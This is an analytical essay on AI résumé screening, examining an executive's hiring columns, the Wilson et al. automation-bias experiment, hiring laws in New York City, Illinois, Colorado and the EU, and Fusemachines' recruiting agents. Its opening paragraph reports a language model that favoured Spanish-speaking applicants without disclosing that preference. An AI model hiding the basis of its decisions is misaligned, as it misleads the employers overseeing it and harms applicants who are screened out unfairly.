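Employers can learn more about a model's bias from an experiment than from the model's account of itself. They can take several hundred real applications, change only the name, run both versions and count how often the result changes in each direction. The same method works for a college, a language or a hobby, but somebody has to think of the trait to test. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest traits after reading sample applications, and found that one of the seven models they tested preferred candidates who spoke Spanish without mentioning that preference.

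Maskey's advice to tune the system is harder to follow. Karvonen and Marks showed that telling a model not to discriminate may fail in realistic conditions. Altering the model's internal representations of race and gender while it ran worked better, typically reducing the gaps to less than one percentage point. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, so it would have to press the supplier to fix the model or stop using it for screening.

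### Setting a fairness standard

Maskey's third remedy is for HR departments to define their own standards of bias and fairness and to periodically audit performance evaluations, training needs and rejected applications. He recognises that organisations disagree about what is fair. Some pay remote employees according to the local cost of living, for example, while others pay the same for the same work everywhere. He doesn't propose a standard for hiring, although an audit needs one.

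An employer could require the software to select applicants at similar rates from each group, or to miss a similar share of the qualified people in each. The system in the table fails both tests. If only 3 per cent of B's rejected applicants were qualified, it would still fail on selection rates but would miss fewer of B's qualified applicants than of A's. Software could also meet a third standard, that changing a name must not change the result, while failing the other two, because it might be using an address instead. The employer should choose its standards before it sees the figures, or it will be tempted to pick one the software passes.

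Maskey suggests that HR teams may set "different thresholds for different groups and situations", which is ambiguous. His example is about pay in different locations, so he may mean only that a company can apply different standards to different kinds of staff or decision. It would be reasonable, for example, to investigate smaller gaps in a job with thousands of applicants than in one with 30, where chance has more effect.

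But a reader could also take him to mean different pass marks for men and women, or for applicants of different races. That advice is legally risky in the United States, because Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, added by Congress in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the groups in the example differed by race or sex, and the employer lowered group B's pass mark from 70 to 62 to raise its selection rate to 30 per cent, it would be using a different cutoff score, which the section forbids.

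Because Congress wrote the provision long before language models scored résumés, an employer might argue that such a score is not a "test", but it should get legal advice before relying on that argument. Section 703(l) does not stop employers from counting results by group, or from designing a better test for future applicants and marking everyone by the same rules. In the example, the employer could find out which features led the software to reject the 82 qualified people in group B, remove any features unrelated to the job, and score all future applicants the new way.

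## Human decisions and legal duties in hiring

A year after his column on hiring bias, Maskey wrote another that divides hiring between software and recruiters. Software would sort résumés, analyse data and help new employees settle in. Recruiters would judge culture fit and soft skills, look after candidates, negotiate, and make the difficult decisions. Most of this is sensible, but letting software sort résumés first brings back a problem he had warned about.

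### How Maskey divides the work

In Maskey's scheme, AI scans hundreds of résumés for the qualifications in the job description, looks for hiring trends and predicts which candidates will succeed. His example is the job site Indeed, which uses AI to interpret and match job descriptions and résumés. Once a new employee starts, AI can answer questions about company policy, deal with paperwork and organise training.

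Mistakes do much less harm at the end of this process than at the beginning. If a chatbot tells a new employee the wrong holiday allowance, a colleague can correct it the next day, but a misread résumé can keep an applicant from getting the job.

Maskey would have recruiters judge culture fit because they know the organisation. They would also test communication, leadership and adaptability through interviews and role play, fill senior and specialised posts, and negotiate pay. But he would have software predict a candidate's success while people assess the candidate's potential, which is nearly the same judgment. A recruiter who sees the prediction first may simply adopt it. Maskey also wants recruiters to give feedback to all candidates, hired or not. That would be good for candidates, but a recruiter who never opened an application would have only the software's score to pass on.

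Maskey would teach recruiters what AI can and cannot do, how data quality affects results, and how algorithms screen résumés and match candidates to jobs. He also wants them to learn the data protection laws, how to avoid discrimination and how to keep candidates' data confidential. He suggests workshops, webinars and industry events, but names no law and doesn't say what recruiters should be able to do afterwards. A useful course would answer practical questions, such as how long the company keeps rejected applications and what to tell a candidate who asks for a copy of their data.

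### Who reads the rejected applications

In his 2022 column, Maskey complained that automated systems screen out qualified people before their applications reach "any human eyes". In 2023 he recommended AI for the initial screening, which creates the same problem unless someone also reads the rejected applications.

Maskey has a partial defence, because software can read all 2,000 applications for 20 jobs, while a busy recruiter might stop after 300, so applications can go unread even without AI. But a recruiter who stops early misses whoever is further down the pile, whereas software with a bad rule misses the same kind of person every time. If many employers buy the same software, that person may be rejected by all of them.

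The best reply is Maskey's own advice from 2022 to check the people the software rejected. Suppose it rejects 1,900 of the 2,000 applicants, and a recruiter spends ten hours reading a random 200 of those applications at three minutes each. If 20 of the 200 are qualified, then probably about 190 of all the rejected applicants are. The recruiter can reinstate the 20 she found, but the other 170 or so stay rejected until the employer either changes the criteria and scores everyone again or reads the remaining applications.

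The review therefore has to happen before the employer fills the jobs. The employer must keep the rejected applications and their scores, decide in advance how many mistakes are too many, and give someone the authority to halt the hiring round. Maskey mentions none of this, and without it the review can only measure harm that has already happened.

An employer could also avoid most of the problem by having recruiters read all 2,000 applications. At three minutes each, this would take 100 hours, or five hours for each job filled, which many employers could spare for a permanent post. The software could still reject people who lack a legally required licence and put the remaining applications in order for recruiters to read.

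### Do people correct biased advice?

In a survey cited by the researcher Kyra Wilson, 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). The figure doesn't show how careful that review is.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what such a review achieves. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who screened résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could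 count how often each group got two of the three interviews.

Participants did the first round without AI. In the next three, they saw recommendations the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. One set was balanced, and one recommended only White or only non-White candidates. The other was moderately biased, and either copied or reversed the racial preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which participants favoured the White candidates.

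| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the AI's bias whichever group it favoured. When the bias was moderate, Wilson and colleagues could not detect a difference between the participants' preferences and the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended only one group, participants resisted slightly but still followed its recommendations most of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs after seeing only non-White candidates recommended.

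The experiment has limits. Few participants were professional recruiters, and none would have to work with the people they chose. Since the four main candidates were about equally good, it was reasonable to use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker. The system never recommended the unqualified man, so the results don't show whether people would accept advice to interview someone who plainly couldn't do the job. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, though, because the researchers discarded every round in which a participant picked the unqualified man.

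Real shortlists often include several similarly strong candidates, and a biased tie-breaker can then decide who gets the interview. A manager who reviews these choices one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each looks defensible on its own.

The results are also discouraging for Maskey's training plan. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring significantly changed how far people followed the recommendations. Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they screened résumés. The test appeared to increase selection of candidates who ran against the stereotype by about 13 per cent, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. No participant took a full course of the kind Maskey proposes, so such a course might do better.

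Changing the order of work looks more promising. A recruiter could record her own choice before she sees the AI's recommendation, and explain any later change. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, but their participants chose fairly evenly between the groups when they had no recommendation to follow.

### Culture fit can carry bias too

Maskey suggests that recruiters hold group discussions and judge from candidates' body language and treatment of others whether they share values such as respect and teamwork. He also wants recruiters to assess whether a candidate would be a "harmonious fit" with the existing team. These judgments are the riskiest of the tasks he gives to people. A candidate who avoids eye contact may be autistic, nervous or from a place where looking down is polite. If everyone on the team is 28 and goes climbing at weekends, a father of three who leaves at five may seem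 a poor fit even if he would do the job just as well.

People can discriminate in hiring without AI. Wilson and colleagues cite a well-known 2004 experiment in which résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding names. Their own participants showed no such preference when they worked without AI, so human bias evidently varies with the setting. But those participants were comparing written qualifications, and judging whether a candidate fits leaves much more room for personal taste.

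Employers can reduce that room by assessing behaviour that the job requires instead of "fit". If teamwork matters, two interviewers can ask every candidate to describe a disagreement with a colleague and how it ended, then score the answers separately before discussing them. The employer should also compare pass rates by group after the interviews, as it would for the software, because interviewers could reintroduce bias that it had corrected in the software.

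### What Maskey has said about regulation

Maskey has said little in public about how governments should regulate AI in companies. He supported AI regulation for Nepal in 2023 and "national guardrails" there in 2026, but gave little detail either time. In his columns on hiring, he tells employers to set their own standards of fairness and recruiters to learn the data protection laws. His December 2023 column does not mention New York City's law on hiring software, although the city had been enforcing it for five months and his company has its headquarters there.

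Neither of two 2023 articles listed on Fusemachines' press page gives Maskey's views on regulation. In WorkLife's *How companies are training next-gen AI talent, to avert skills shortage*, he discusses the shortage of senior AI engineers and complains that courses don't keep up with new discoveries. Digiday's *As AI attention builds, so does the tension* covers that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It quotes Bharat Krish, an adviser to Fusemachines, who was speaking for himself when he called signing such a letter "futile", but it doesn't quote Maskey.

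### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, comes closest to Maskey's advice on auditing. According to Quartz, employers must disclose that they use AI in hiring, audit the software for bias every year, and let candidates ask what data it collects about them. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. The audit also does not have to check whether rejected candidates were qualified.

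The law also has a large gap because it applies only if the software replaces a person's judgment or substantially assists it, for example because the employer gives the score more weight than anything else. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have the final say. GeekWire reported in 2024 that Wilson thought such exemptions could make selections more biased, because people sometimes trust technology more than they trust other people. Her later experiment supports that worry. An employer could truthfully say that a person made every choice, even if the choices closely matched the software's.

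Enforcement has been weak. Kelley and Rogers, in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace*, report that the responsible city department cannot open investigations on its own initiative and had received no complaints as of 2024. They cite a Cornell study that found, in their words, that most employers had "simply opted out of complying". They criticize most regulation in this field and think existing discrimination law already covers AI, but their point about complaints is still strong. Rejected applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used, and an employer that ignores the law won't tell them.

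Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to notify candidates, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has also forbidden employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in hiring and many other employment decisions. The amendment requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions, and bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait.

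The Illinois amendment requires no yearly audit, but it reaches further than New York City's law because it applies to the results of using the software. An employer cannot rely on having published a report if its software still discriminates. Employers therefore have a reason to follow Maskey's advice to look for proxies and check rejected applicants.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI in hiring along with lending, housing and other important decisions. As passed, it required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, assess their systems' effects and notify applicants. Rejected applicants would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a person. This law comes closer than the other American laws to giving applicants a right to human oversight.

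The 2024 text of Colorado's law is a poor guide to employers' current duties. The governor asked for changes the day he signed it, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Kelley and Rogers expected lawmakers to amend its main provisions before then. Employers hiring in Colorado should rely on the current statute, rather than older summaries, for both their duties and the starting date.

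California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). The bill would have required written notice of AI use and stopped employers from relying solely on AI for decisions. The governor objected that it was too broad and would burden employers using "even the most innocuous tools".

The EU's AI Act treats software that screens or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. An employer using such software must tell applicants so and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The supplier must design the system so that those people can understand its limits and override it. A recruiter who just clicks "approve" 500 times a day would not satisfy these rules. The Act also refers to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Wilson and colleagues observed.

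The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in late 2025. Asanify's *AI News Digest, April 7*, a blog post by an HR software vendor, reported in 2026 that the EU was seeking an extra year. Employers should confirm the revised date before planning around it. A separate ban on most AI that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025, so employers in the EU should be very wary of tools that rate a candidate's enthusiasm from their face or voice.

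OnLabor mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue, but those maximums are for practices the Act bans outright. The limit for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent.

European employers already have a related duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. There are exceptions, but an employer that lets software reject applications no person has read is taking a legal risk regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Reading a sample of the rejections does not remove that risk, because no person has considered the applicants outside the sample.

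### What Fusemachines sells to recruiters

Since 2023, Maskey's company has moved into the work his column discusses. On 14 July 2026 it announced four AI agents for recruiters in a press release carried by IT Business Net, *Fusemachines Announces Agentic AI Suite for Talent Acquisition* (2026). On 29 October it followed with compliance features for its hiring platform, described in another company release on the same site, *Fusemachines Rolls Out Compliance Features in HireFoundry.ai* (2026). The table summarises the company's own descriptions.

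| Product | What it does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Shortlisting Agent | Compares résumés with the job's requirements and explains the evidence | The recruiter decides who advances |
| Pacing and Signal Agent | Advises less experienced recruiters on pace, priorities and follow-up questions | The recruiter decides whether to take the advice |
| Candidate Trust Agent | Points out inconsistencies between applications, résumés and screening calls | The recruiter decides whether to seek clarification |
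| Interview Agent | Suggests questions during an interview and produces material for evaluating the candidate | The recruiter chooses the questions and assesses the candidate |
| AI Usage Consent Module | Explains the Interview Agent's role and asks for consent | The candidate decides whether the agent takes part |

In the July release, Maskey said that the agents would "strengthen recruiter judgment, not replace it". His 2023 column took the same position in principle, but it said that AI still had trouble judging soft skills and left interviews to people. The Interview Agent now takes part in interviews, although the recruiter still leads them. Six months before the column, WorkLife had reported that Fusemachines was already developing an "Interviewing Agent" to reduce the time its engineers spent interviewing candidates.

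The Shortlisting Agent raises the same difficulty as the column, because Fusemachines says recruiters decide who advances but doesn't say whether they must open the applications of applicants who don't advance. The agent's explanations may help a recruiter check individual cases, but an employer would need to test whether the explanations match how the agent assessed the applicants.

Fusemachines says that its Trust Agent presents evidence without deciding whether anyone committed fraud, but the agent's warnings could still harm honest applicants. For example, a woman who changed her surname when she married may have documents that don't match, and a recruiter who sees a warning beside her name may quietly prefer somebody else. An employer should count how often the agent raises warnings for each group, and how many turn out to have an innocent explanation.

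If the company's account is accurate, the consent module gives candidates a real choice. If a candidate declines, the recruiter carries on alone and the Interview Agent does not join, transcribe or analyse the call. This fits well with the Illinois law on video interviews. The release describes no similar choice for the Shortlisting Agent, which can affect many more applicants. It also does not explain how an employer would keep a refusal from counting against a candidate, and people who badly want a job may feel they have to agree. Fusemachines acknowledges that employers may also need audits, privacy protections and safeguards against discrimination.

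Neither release gives figures on accuracy, bias or how often recruiters overrule the agents. The company's main evidence is its own use of the product. BriefGlance's *Fusemachines' AI Now Co-Pilots 100% of Its Technical Interviews* repeats the company's claims of more consistent evaluations and faster hiring, and quotes Maskey as saying that this use "validates our platform" while preserving human judgment and fairness. Using the product shows that Fusemachines trusts it, but interviewers could become more consistent by making the same mistake every time, and faster hiring is not evidence of fairness. A buyer should ask for selection rates by group and a comparison of interviewers' choices with and without the agent, similar to the one by Wilson and colleagues.

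AI Twin, which Fusemachines also announced in 2026, goes beyond recruiting. Disrupts' *Fusemachines unveils AI Twin to put digital staff in meetings* describes it as a "digital-employee concept" and says it raises urgent questions about delegation and accountability. For example, if a manager sent a twin to a meeting to choose job candidates, the others might take its opinion for hers. The company would need to decide beforehand whether the twin may only take notes and report back, or also speak for her and agree to a decision.
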